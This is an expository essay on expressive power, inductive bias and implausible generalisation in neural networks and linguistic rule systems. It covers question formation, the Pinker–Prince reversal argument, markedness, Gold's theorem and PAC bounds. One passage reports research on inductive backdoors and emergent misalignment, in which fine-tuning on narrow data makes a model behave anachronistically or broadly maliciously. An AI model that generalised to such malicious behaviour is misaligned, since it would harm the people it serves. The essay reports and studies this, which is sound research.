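# Expressive power and implausible generalisation in neural networks and rule systems

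## Expressive power, learnability and inductive bias

The expressive power of a learning system is the range of rules it can represent. A neural network or grammar formalism with high expressive power can capture intricate patterns, but it can also represent patterns that nobody wants it to learn. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that a neural model of English verbs could learn to reverse a word as easily as to copy it. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, have a similar worry. A network flexible enough to learn the intended goal can usually represent unintended goals that fit its training just as well.

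English questions are a standard small example. Two rules could turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" A speaker could move the main verb's auxiliary or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give the same result on most simple sentences, but they differ on "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", which no speaker of English would say.

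McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained small neural networks only on questions for which the two rules give the same result, then tested them on sentences like the zebra example. Two common designs that read a sentence word by word generalised in opposite ways. In otherwise matched set-ups, the median GRU network began the question with the right auxiliary 78 per cent of the time, and the median LSTM network 5 per cent. For a third design, the figure ranged from 17 to 90 per cent across runs that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.

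### The terms

A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of all rules or functions it can represent, and its *expressive power* is how large and varied that set is. McCoy and colleagues' third design could evidently represent something close to either question rule, since some runs came close to one and some to the other. Its expressive power therefore cannot explain which rule a given run learned.

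*Learnability* is whether a given learner reaches the right rule from a realistic amount of data. Statistical learning theory has an exact version of this idea, which *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out for yes/no classification. A hypothesis space is "probably approximately correct" learnable if, for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, some finite number of examples is enough for the learner to come within that margin of the best rule in the space, with that confidence. The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the space is.

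The guarantee is relative to the space, so the best rule in a badly chosen space may still be bad. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. The zebra sentences are designed to break that assumption, so a learner with an excellent guarantee for familiar sentences can still produce nonsense on these new ones.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over another when both fit the data. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) isolates it by training networks on a single example. An example in which ten a's become twenty b's fits both "double the length" and "add ten". Most of the networks came close to adding when the example was ten letters long. With longer examples, a considerable share moved towards doubling.

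### Three inputs and 256 rules

A much smaller problem shows what a bias does, because we can list every possible rule. Each rule maps three yes/no inputs to a yes or no answer. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 means that the first two inputs are yes and the third is no. The inputs have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives one of two answers to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

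Suppose the learner sees the right answer for six of the eight inputs: no for 000 and 001, yes for 010, 011, 100 and 101. Each example halves the number of rules that fit, so four remain. They differ only on the two unseen inputs, 110 and 111.

| Rule that fits all six examples | Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of the first two inputs is yes | yes | yes | 2 |
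| Exactly one of the first two inputs is yes | no | no | 4 |
| Exactly one of the first two is yes, or all three are | no | yes | 5 |
| At least one of the first two is yes, but not all three | yes | no | 5 |

(Length here is the smallest number of times that a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" has to mention an input.)

On each of the two unseen inputs, two rules output yes and two output no, so a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the data has learned nothing about either input. Chan (2020) makes the same point in *Is Learning Feasible?* with different labels, for which "exactly one input is yes" and "an odd number of inputs are yes" both fit all six examples but disagree about 111. More data of the same kind does not change this, because the rules that fit always split evenly on any input the learner has not seen.

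One solution is a *restriction*, an inductive bias that removes rules from the hypothesis space. For example, a learner might consider only six rules: copy one of the three inputs, or negate one of them. Any two of these rules disagree on at least four of the eight possible inputs. Six examples leave only two inputs unseen, so any two rules disagree on at least two of the examples, and at most one rule can fit them all. If the true rule is "copy the second input", four well-chosen examples are enough to identify it, and the learner then predicts the remaining inputs correctly.

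Suppose, though, that the true rule is "exactly one of the first two inputs is yes", which agrees with the labels above. After the first four examples, the only rule left is "copy the second input". The learner wrongly answers no for 100, and no remaining rule gives a different answer. The fifth example removes this last rule. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes how the set of rules can become empty in this way, and adds that one mislabelled example can cause it even when the right rule was in the space. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, call a restriction correct only if the space it leaves contains the target. The designer can at least tell from an empty set that something has gone wrong, but had no such signal after the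 fourth example.

The alternative is a *preference*, an inductive bias that keeps all rules available but ranks some above others. Suppose the learner keeps all 256 rules and uses the shortest one that fits the examples. After four examples it too picks "copy the second input" and gets the input 100 wrong. It can then move to "at least one of the first two", which is right about 101 and wrong about 110. Once it has seen the answer for 110, it moves to the true rule and predicts 111 correctly. Needing seven of the eight labels is inefficient, but the learner made a prediction at every stage and could change its rule after each wrong one.

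How short a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. If we add a connective meaning "exactly one of these two", the first two rules in the table both have length two, and a preference for shorter rules no longer favours either. Sterkenburg makes the general point that any measure of an individual rule's simplicity changes under harmless redescription, while the flexibility of a whole hypothesis space does not.

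Short rules are not guaranteed to be true either. Averaged over all 256 rules that could be true, every learner scores exactly half on the inputs it has not seen, whatever its bias. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average across all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about are far from a random draw because they share a lot of structure. It also argues that a preference for short programs is enough for learning on data that a short program could generate. The case for any *simplicity bias*, a preference for rules with short descriptions or low complexity, relies on the empirical claim that real problems have this kind of structure.

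Language models seem to have a bias of this sort. *HypoSpace* (2025) tests whether models can list the many hypotheses that fit incomplete evidence. Many of the models over-produced simple hypotheses, and on the harder Boolean tasks none found any of the valid formulas with four or five operations.

### How sharp the distinction is

The same distinction has other names. Gordon and desJardins speak of representational and procedural bias, and *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) of hard and soft bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it with curve fitting. A restriction allows only curves of low degree, such as a straight line or a parabola, whereas a preference allows a polynomial of high degree, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, but adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the degree of each term, for instance the sum of γʲwⱼ² with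 γ greater than 1. If the points lie on a line, that line is the perfect fit with the smallest penalty, and the higher terms stay at zero unless they are needed to fit the data.

The example also suggests that a strong enough preference acts as a restriction. If γ is large enough, no realistic amount of data will justify a fourth-degree term. Practical systems often combine preferences and restrictions. *ALBI* (2026) describes a learner of logical rules whose designer declares which terms a rule may use. A language model proposes candidate rules within those limits, and a separate program checks them against the examples.

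Some linguists doubt that the distinction is very useful. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz point out that every learner has a hard constraint, since its hypothesis space is a fixed set of computable rules. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, accept this but call it trivial. They find it surprising that the limits of the space explain so little about how large neural networks generalise, while the ranking of hypotheses within it explains so much. This seems right, since changing the random seed in the zebra experiment changed the outcome without changing the space, but it does not show that a more restricted space would not have helped.

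### What "implausible" means

An *implausible generalisation* is behaviour on new cases that fits the training data but that people judge unnatural or unwanted. That judgement has to come from outside the data. For example, the table above gives no reason to think the rule "at least one of the first two, but not all three" is unnatural, and it could be a club's entry condition.

In linguistics, the standard for plausible generalisation is human language. An *impossible language* is an artificial language with rules that no human language is thought to use, such as placing a word by counting from the start of the sentence. By this standard, a learner that readily learns such rules is generalising implausibly. The standard is open to question, because Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as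 accurately as the real language.

In AI the standard is the designer's intention, which can lead to the opposite judgement. A programmer who asks for a function that reverses a string wants the rule that Pinker and Prince cited against the verb model. Conversely, a model may learn a rule that seems natural to people but is not the one its designer intended.

### Hard to learn, and too easy to learn

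A learner may be unable to find a rule even when its hypothesis space contains that rule. Sometimes the obstacle is computation. Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved that, for some richer classes of yes/no rules, no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples unless R = NP, which would mean that a randomised method can quickly solve any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

More often the obstacle is the training. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, on the question-formation data. They compared five training objectives across several grammatical tasks, and only predicting every word of the text consistently led to the rule that follows sentence structure. One of the less reliable objectives used the same kind of network and the same sentences but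 scored the model only on the output. McCoy and colleagues had concluded that human-like generalisation may need syntactic structure in the network itself, but for transformers, at least, changing the objective was enough.

The mix of training examples matters as much. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks were trained to form questions and, as a side task, to copy sentences. Every network scored 100 per cent on familiar sentences. But when none of the sentences to be copied had a clause inside the subject, the networks failed to learn the structural rule for questions with all 50 random seeds. When all of them had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

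Conversely, a rule can be easy to learn but unwanted. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the reply to a request for a bird species was a 19th-century name no longer in use. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century on subjects unrelated to birds, for example giving the number of US states as 38.

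The rules "use the old names when someone asks about birds" and "behave as if it is the 19th century" fit those 208 examples equally well. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned the broad rule because the narrow one is more complex for the model. Its earlier training text has many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who speak that way only when discussing birds. They offer this explanation after the fact and do not claim that it would have predicted the result.

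A related experiment in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives the idea some support. Models trained on narrowly harmful data can become broadly malicious. They can learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution was measurably more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict this broad effect, which may also be more sensitive to experimental conditions than the early reports implied. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the malicious behaviour almost at once, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when the experimenters evened out the length of the responses.

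There are three broad views on expressive power and implausible generalisation. The first is that we should restrict what a learner or formalism can represent, so that it cannot express absurd rules. The second is that we should keep the space of rules large and rank its members. The third is a warning that flexible learners tend to favour unwanted solutions, because such solutions are numerous or because some of them are simpler than the intended one. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether networks learn what they can represent, whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, whether narrower learners generalise more plausibly, and whether limits on a model still hold once someone builds a larger system around it.

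## The case that a rule formalism should exclude impossible rules

Generative linguists, who describe each language by a system of explicit rules, have made the fullest case for restricting what a learner can represent. They point out that many grammars fit the limited set of sentences a child hears, yet children quickly learn much the same grammar as the people around them. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky argued that a theory of grammar should explain how a child settles on one of these grammars.

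Chomsky set two standards for a theory of grammar. A theory is *descriptively adequate* if it makes available, for every human language, a grammar that matches what its speakers know. It is *explanatorily adequate* if it also selects that grammar from the kind of data a child receives. A very permissive theory can easily meet the first standard, because the right grammar will be among the huge number it allows, but it doesn't help select that grammar from the child's data.

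A theorist can narrow the choice by a restriction, which limits the candidates, or by a preference, which ranks them. Chomsky used both. He ranked grammars by length, preferring the one that needs fewer symbols in a fixed notation. His example was the English auxiliary. A tense marker comes first, optionally followed by a modal such as "will", then the perfect "have", then the progressive "be". Three optional elements give eight sequences, and a grammar that lists them all needs 20 symbols. If brackets mark optional elements, one rule with four symbols is enough: Tense (Modal) (Perfect) (Progressive). Berwick (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, describes this as compression. The shorter grammar captures a regularity in the data that the longer one merely lists.

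In an invented language where the same elements rotate, Tense–Modal–Perfect–Progressive can also appear as Modal–Perfect–Progressive–Tense, and so on. Chomsky's list for this language also has 20 symbols, but brackets do not shorten it. A linguist who adopts the bracket notation is therefore claiming that children look for optional elements in a fixed order and do not look for rotations. A child who hears "yesterday John arrived" and "John arrived yesterday" will not conclude that "arrived yesterday John" is English too. A notation with a symbol for rotation would lead to the opposite prediction, so Chomsky regarded the choice of notation as an empirical question.

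Chomsky did not think ranking was enough, however. If the class of possible grammars is very wide, there may be no formal property that separates the right ones from the many others that fit the same data. He thought that tightening the constraints on what counts as a grammar was generally more promising than refining the ranking.

### Natural and unnatural sound rules

Chomsky and Morris Halle applied the length measure to pronunciation in *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968). They described each speech sound as a set of features, each marked plus or minus. For example, a sound is [+voice] if the vocal cords vibrate and [+back] if the body of the tongue is drawn back. The length of a rule is roughly the number of features it contains.

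In the last chapter they conceded that this approach was "overly formal". Someone could swap features around, or reverse their signs, throughout the description of English. The result might violate the principles that govern human languages, but nothing in the theory would reveal it. They gave many examples, including this pair:

| Rule | Sounds that change | Change | Sound that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
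| Natural rule | [−anterior] | becomes [−back] | [−consonantal, −back] |
| Its twin | [−anterior] | becomes [−back] | [−consonantal, −voice] |

The [−anterior] sounds here are consonants made towards the back of the mouth, such as k and g, and both rules move them forward. The natural rule does this before vowels and glides made at the front of the mouth, such as i and e, so the tongue gets into position early. The Slavic languages had a rule of this kind. The twin moves the consonants forward before a vowel or glide made without vibrating the vocal cords, which does not require the tongue to move forward. Chomsky and Halle called this type of rule unknown and implausible. Yet each rule mentions four features, so the length measure ranks them equally.

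Their repair used *markedness*, an idea from the Prague linguists Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson. Most features have an expected, or unmarked, value, which often depends on the other features of the sound. Universal conventions fill in these values, so only unexpected, or marked, values add to a system's complexity score. The common vowel system a, i, u, e, o scores six, while two less natural five-vowel systems score eight and ten.

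The conventions also apply to the output of rules. When Slavic k moved forward, it became a "ch" sound, which differs from k in three features besides [back]. The linguist needs to write only [−back] in the rule, because the conventions supply the other three changes. A rule that moved k forward but blocked those changes would be longer, and so less highly valued.

Markedness penalises unnatural rules but does not exclude them. It also fails to handle the twin rule above, which Chomsky and Halle introduced to show a remaining problem. They suggested that a theory could treat assimilation, in which a sound becomes more like its neighbour, as a special process that copies a feature only onto the same feature. Backness could then spread from a vowel to a consonant, but voicing could not turn into backness. This would exclude such rules outright, but Chomsky and Halle did not work out the proposal.

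Few phonologists adopted the marking conventions as a repair. *On the Subsequent Development of the 'Standard Theory' in Phonology*, a review from the late 1970s, reports no known attempt since 1968 to use them in describing a language. One reason it gives is that the conventions rate patterns of sounds, not the processes that produce them. For instance, many languages avoid clusters that mix voiced and voiceless consonants. In Russian the first consonant changes to match the second, in English endings the second changes to match the first, and other languages break the cluster up. The conventions can mark the mixed cluster as unexpected, but they cannot express that the Russian solution is apparently by far the most expected.

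The notation had a similar problem with abbreviations. Suppose a language turns t into d between vowels and into s before i. Both rules begin with t, so Chomsky and Halle's curly brackets merge them into one shorter rule. If the merged rule were a real unit, a later change that extended the first part to p and k should also extend the second, so that p and k become f and x before i. The review calls this exceedingly unlikely. In Finnish, by contrast, two rules that both weaken consonants seem to have changed together, since both lost the same condition on stress. Whether two rules belong together seems to depend on what they do to the sounds, which the notation does not reflect.

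A formalism that excluded all unnatural rules would exclude some rules that real languages have. Phonologists use the term "crazy rules" for those with no apparent phonetic motive. They arise because a language keeps changing after a rule has formed, and the original motive can disappear. A linguist therefore needs a line between odd and impossible rules, but the review argues that natural and unnatural processes form a continuum. Some later phonologists have looked for a computational line instead and proposed that sound patterns are subregular, meaning that devices weaker than a general finite-state machine can describe them.

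### Grammars that can generate anything

In syntax, the worry about excess power rested on a theorem. The grammars in *Aspects* first build a *deep structure* for a sentence, then apply rules called transformations, which move, copy and delete parts of it to produce the sentence people say. Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie showed that such grammars can generate any *recursively enumerable* set of sentences, meaning any set whose members a computer program could list, given unlimited time. The claim that every human language has a transformational grammar therefore excludes very little.

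Berwick, in *Strong Generative Capacity, Weak Generative Capacity, and Modern Linguistic Theories*, explains how unlimited deletion can prevent a program from deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. Suppose the program tests a sentence by reconstructing its deep structure. If the deep structure has a known maximum size, the program needs only a limited amount of memory, which can be in only so many states. Once the program has run for more steps than there are states, it must be repeating itself, so we can stop it and conclude that the sentence is ungrammatical. But if transformations can delete any amount of material, a short sentence may have a deep structure of any size, and there is no point at which we can safely stop.

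Peters gave an example of how quickly deep structures can grow. On the analysis of the time, the deep structure of "Their sitting down promises to steady the canoe" contains "their sitting down" twice, as the subject of "promises" and as the subject of "steady", and a transformation deletes the second copy. A speaker can make this whole sentence the subject of a longer one, as in "Their sitting down promising to steady the canoe threatens to spoil the joke." The new subject also appears twice in the deep structure, and each copy contains the earlier repetition. Each further step adds a few words to the sentence but at least doubles the number of clauses in its deep structure.

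This growth is exponential but limited for any given sentence. Other constructions remove the limit. John Kimball showed how a transformation could compare two strings generated by simple rules, delete them if they matched, and leave only selected symbols. With suitable starting rules, this procedure can produce any recursively enumerable set.

The result looked like a serious failure to people who wanted the formalism itself to define what a human language could be. It was one reason some linguists turned to less powerful formalisms. Generalized phrase structure grammar was designed to generate only *context-free* languages, which rules can produce by replacing one symbol at a time, regardless of the symbols around it. Lexical-functional grammar allowed a larger class of languages, but one still far smaller than the class of all recursively enumerable sets.

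Berwick doubted that the theorem justified this move. By 1984, transformational grammar had dropped the deletion rules that the theorem depends on. In the newer theory, a phrase that moves leaves a silent marker behind, and a silent pronoun stands where the old analysis had a deleted copy of the subject, so the underlying structure grows roughly in proportion to the sentence. Berwick defended transformational grammar but accepted that unlimited power would have been a fault.

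His other, more fundamental doubt is whether the class of languages is the right thing to measure. We cannot say that all and only human languages are context-free. And lexical-functional grammar, which its designers meant to be less powerful, can describe some strikingly unnatural grammars that the newer transformational theory cannot, because it can test whether two whole tree structures agree, while the transformational theory compares only unordered sets of features. So a formalism from a smaller mathematical class does not necessarily have rules more like those of human languages.

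A small class can also be a poor fit for rules that people do want. Berwick shows this with palindromes made of the letters a and b, up to some maximum length n. A finite-state machine can recognise this set because it is finite. But the machine has no memory beyond its current state, so it needs a separate state for each possible first half of the string. The longest palindromes have 2ⁿᐟ² possible first halves, or 1,024 when n is 20. A context-free grammar needs only a few rules, which put the same letter at both ends of a shorter palindrome, and raising n requires few changes or none. The finite-state machine can describe the palindromes only by listing them, and Berwick argues that generalized phrase structure grammar has the same defect. In the worst case, the number of categories it needs doubles with every extra phrase that moves out of its normal place.

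The palindrome pattern somewhat resembles real syntax, because in nested clauses the first subject goes with the last verb. But a mirror image is about as unnatural as a rule for changing the sounds of a word can be.

### Reversing a word as easily as copying it

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a neural network that learned to turn English verbs into their past tense. It used the same procedure for "walk" and "go" and had no explicit rule for adding "-ed". Two years later Pinker and Prince published a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*, in which they concluded, among other things, that the model could easily learn rules that no human language has.

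The argument depends on how Rumelhart and McClelland's model represents a word. Its input is a layer of unordered units, each either on or off. But order matters in a word, since "pit" and "tip" have the same sounds. The model therefore uses overlapping triples of sounds, known as Wickelphones after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren. With # for the edge of a word, "strip" becomes the set #st, str, tri, rip, ip#. The overlaps are normally enough to reconstruct the word, so the triples can be in any order.

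A unit for every possible triple of sounds would have required 45,325 units in each layer and over two billion connections. It would also have obscured similarities between sounds. People know that the past tense of an invented verb "to Bach" would end in a t sound, as in "walked", because the last consonant of "Bach" is voiceless, even though no ordinary English word contains that consonant. The model's units therefore stand for triples of features, called Wickelfeatures, one from each of three neighbouring sounds. One of the Wickelfeatures for "ipt" is vowel–unvoiced–interrupted. After some trimming, there were 460 of these units for the stem and 460 for the past tense, with 211,600 connections linking every input unit to every output unit.

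All connection weights start at zero. In training, the model receives a verb stem, and a program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the program slightly raises the weights from the active input units and lowers that unit's threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the reverse. After about 200 passes through 420 verbs, the model gave the correct past tense for the verbs it had seen, including "went" for "go".

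Now suppose that we want this network to copy words unchanged. Each input unit ABC should switch on the output unit ABC and no other. Pinker and Prince describe the simplest solution, in which the weight from ABC to ABC rises from 0 to 1 and the other 459 weights from that unit stay at 0. To reverse words instead, ABC should switch on CBA. One weight from each input unit again rises from 0 to 1, and the other 459 again stay at 0. For "pit", written in whole sounds to keep it short, the two rules look like this:

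| Input unit | Output unit when copying | Output unit when reversing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| #pi | #pi | ip# |
| pit | pit | tip |
| it# | it# | #ti |

The last column contains exactly the triples of "tip". Copying and reversing therefore need the same number of weight changes of the same size. Training does not favour either mapping, because the procedure never uses the labels on the units. If we renamed every output unit ABC as CBA, a training run on copying would become a training run on reversing, step for step. Pinker and Prince add that most other changes to a word would require adjusting the weights considerably more. An arbitrary re-pairing of units would usually produce triples that do not fit together, whereas reversal always produces a possible string.

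They treat this as a failure to meet the general requirement that a system for representing language "should exclude the impossible". No known language forms words by reversing other words, although nothing in physics or physiology prevents it. They conclude that such rules are absent "presumably because they cannot be mentally represented".

A rule might be missing from the world's languages even if the mind can represent it, because it is hard to learn or because no ordinary series of sound changes would produce it. Most people can work out that "pit" backwards is "tip", so the human mind can represent reversal in some form. The claim must therefore be narrowed to say that the part of the mind that forms words cannot represent reversal, and the absence of reversal from known languages is only indirect evidence for that.

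The calculation also supports a weaker conclusion than the demand for exclusion, namely that the model has no preference for copying over reversing. A designer could give it one by starting the weights between matching units slightly above zero. The network could still learn reversal, but it would need more training to do so. The calculation does not establish whether a good theory must go further and make reversal impossible.

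The model's coding made an absurd rule easy, but it also left out real distinctions and obscured real similarities. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes *albal*, "straight", from *albalbal*, "ramrod straight", but both words contain the same set of triples, so a code based on Wickelphones cannot tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, even though changes between such forms are fairly frequent in the history of languages ("bird" was once "brid"). Even adding a d to "kill" means replacing the triple il# with two new ones, ild and ld#. Pinker and Prince trace both kinds of failure to the triples, which have to both preserve the order of the sounds and pick out the contexts that matter for rules.

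### Is the coding at fault, or the network?

Defenders of neural networks could reply to that diagnosis by blaming the input. Stevan Harnad, who debated the paper with its authors on a mailing list in 1988, accepted their analysis of the Wickelfeatures but thought it showed only that this code was a poor choice, because it might hide the regularities of the past tense. He was sceptical about what networks had achieved so far, but saw no obstacle in principle to a statistical learner picking up a default rule from enough examples.

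In *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)*, Pinker and Prince (1988) answered that they had never said otherwise. They were concerned with how children actually learn, not with "what nets can or cannot do in principle". They granted that some networks might learn the past tense, and that anyone could wire up a network to behave exactly like a rule-learning algorithm. Their conclusions applied to networks that directly associate the sound features of one form with those of another.

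Pinker and Prince also had some evidence that the triples were not the whole problem. Dania Egedi and Richard Sproat had built a past-tense network with three layers instead of two, a different learning procedure, and features tied to positions in the word rather than to neighbouring sounds. Pinker and Prince said its successes and failures were virtually identical to those of the original. This is a useful test of the reply about coding, but it covers only the English past tense, so it does not show how easily the new network would have learned to reverse words.

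Harnad's reply is only partly right about reversal. The tie in difficulty between copying and reversing depends on the triples, which make reversal a matter of pairing each unit with a different partner. But a similar tie exists in any two-layer network where every input unit starts with the same connection to every output unit, since nothing marks one output unit as the natural counterpart of an input unit. A different code changes which rules are simple re-pairings, but some of those rules will still be absurd. Removing the tie requires some bias in the connections or the training as well as a better code. Modern language models have a very different design, so experiments are needed to show whether they learn reversed or otherwise impossible languages as easily as real ones.

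Pinker and Prince argued that if a designer uses a theory of rules to choose a network's features and connections, the theory explains the network's behaviour, and the network is only one way of implementing it. This argument is fair when the designer copies a particular rule, but less convincing if a general bias built into the network, one just as useful for vision or reading, is enough to produce the behaviour.

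That possibility was much of the original model's appeal. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, look back on the dispute from the connectionist side. They stress that, apart from its task and its coding of sounds, the model consisted of generic parts that could also be used outside language. Its lack of specifically linguistic limits was therefore deliberate. They do not think it is clear who won the debate, but they argue that the model's central ideas have since spread through the study of language. Many linguists at the time thought that generic parts could not be enough. They cited formal results, such as E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem, as evidence that children could not learn a language unless some of its core properties were innate.

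## What learnability theorems say about restricting the hypothesis space

Gold's theorem, from *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), is about learners who hear only correct sentences. A language here is a set of strings. A teacher chooses one language from a known class and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, as long as every string appears eventually. After each string the learner guesses a language. The learner *identifies* the language *in the limit* if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess, even though nobody tells it that the guess is correct.

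*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) points out that any single language is trivially learnable in this sense, because a learner could always guess that language. It is harder for one learner to identify every language in a class. Gold proved that this is impossible if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

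### Why every learner fails

An alphabet of one letter is enough to show the problem. Let L₁ be the language {a}, L₂ the language {a, aa}, L₃ the language {a, aa, aaa}, and so on. Let L∞ be the infinite language of all strings of a's. Suppose some learner can identify all of these languages.

The teacher starts by repeating "a" until the learner guesses L₁, which it must eventually do because "a" repeated forever is a fair presentation of L₁. The teacher then adds "aa" and repeats both strings until the learner guesses L₂, then adds "aaa", and so on. If the learner at some stage never guesses the next language, the teacher repeats the same strings forever, and the learner fails to identify a finite language. If the learner always guesses the next language, the teacher eventually presents every string of a's. That is a fair presentation of L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often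 and so fails to identify L∞. The same argument works for any infinite language if the teacher adds its strings one by one.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) stresses that the theorem applies to every possible learner, whatever its memory or biases, so no preference among the languages helps. A learner that prefers the smallest language that fits will never settle on L∞, and a learner that prefers L∞ will never abandon it, since every string it hears fits L∞. The philosophers Fiona Cowie and Jesse Prinz had suggested that children learn language without correction because they favour certain kinds of hypothesis or notice when a sentence they expect never turns up. Johnson replies that learners who do these things still fail on Gold's class.

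Correction helps, because a learner that also hears strings labelled as wrong can guess L∞ until the first wrong string, and from then on guess the set of correct strings it has heard so far. Another way to help is to remove L∞ from the class. A learner that always guesses the set of strings heard so far will then identify every finite language.

Researchers have also relaxed the definition of success. In the example above, a learner allowed two guesses at a time could always guess L∞ and the set of strings seen so far, and one of the two would eventually be right and stay right. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) gives the exact condition for lists of any length, and gives classes for which k guesses are too few but k + 1 are enough. Other work gives the learner more information. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026),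 Peng and colleagues let the learner see the steps by which a machine accepts each string, which makes much larger classes identifiable.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages are learnable from correct examples alone. If the languages in a class can be listed one after another, the class is learnable if and only if every language in it has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that no other language in the class contains T and is a subset of L. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) states this in symbols: for any language L′ in the class, if T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L, then L′ = L.

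Tell-tales are enough for a learner that works down the list. It guesses the first language that contains everything it has heard and whose tell-tale it has heard in full. A wrong language may come before the target on the list. If it lacks some string of the target, the learner will eventually hear that string and rule the language out. If it contains the whole target and more, its tell-tale includes a string from outside the target, so the learner never hears the full tell-tale and never guesses that language. The learner therefore settles on the target. A computer program also needs a way to find the tell-tales, and *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that their existence alone does not provide one.

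In the one-letter example, each finite language is its own tell-tale. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings is contained in the smaller language Lₙ, where n is the length of the longest string in the set.

Learnability therefore depends more on how the languages overlap than on how many there are. The class of all finite languages over the full English alphabet is learnable, while the one-letter class above is not. Johnson gives an even simpler case, an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence, so a learner can identify the language from the first sentence it receives.

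This weakens one motive for moving to less powerful grammars. Context-free grammars can generate far fewer languages than transformational grammars, but they can generate every finite language and many infinite ones, so Gold's theorem still applies. It applies even to the *regular* languages, which a finite-state machine can recognise. A restriction that solves Gold's problem has to remove particular languages, and the remaining class may still be very large.

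### What the theorem implies about children

The linguists who cited Gold's theorem as evidence for innate knowledge argued that if children learn without correction, something must limit the languages they consider. Johnson objects that Gold's definition of learning differs greatly from what children do. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible presentation of a language but may take any amount of time. A child only has to cope with ordinary speech and may end up with a slightly different language from its parents, but has to finish within a few years and, by an estimate Johnson cites, about 4.3 million sentences. Neither kind of learnability implies the other, so the theorem leaves open whether children need such a limit.

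Gold also required the learner to identify the language. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) requires only that the learner eventually produce new strings from the language. It proves that for every countable list of infinite languages, some learner can do this, even when no learner can identify the language.

One of their examples has just two candidates, the language of all strings and the language of all strings of even length. A learner can identify the right one in the limit by guessing the even-length language until it sees a string of odd length, then switching to the language of all strings. But no fixed number of examples is enough, because the teacher can present any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one. Producing correct strings is much easier, since any new string of even length belongs to both languages. However, if the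 target is the language of all strings, a learner using this strategy may produce no odd-length strings for a long time. In the general case, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method may draw its strings from increasingly sparse subsets of the target. At least in this idealised setting, an unrestricted learner can therefore produce correct strings without having found the rule.

### How many examples a finite class needs

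For "probably approximately correct" learning from a random sample, a different theorem gives an actual number of examples. Suppose that a learner considers a finite set of yes/no rules, H, and picks any rule in H that fits all its examples. Then a sufficient number of examples, m, is

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules in H and ln is the natural logarithm. The error ε is the largest share of new cases on which we allow the chosen rule to be wrong, and δ is the largest chance we accept of choosing a rule whose error is greater than ε.

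In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

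This example uses rules with ten yes/no inputs and sets ε and δ to 0.05. The inputs can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values, so without any restriction there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Restricting the rules to conjunctions, such as "input 1 is yes and input 4 is no", leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049, because a conjunction can require each input to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it.

| Hypothesis space | ln\|H\| for ten inputs | Examples for ten inputs | Examples for eleven inputs |
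| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conjunctions | 10.99 | 280 | 302 |
| All yes/no rules | 709.78 | 14,256 | 28,452 |

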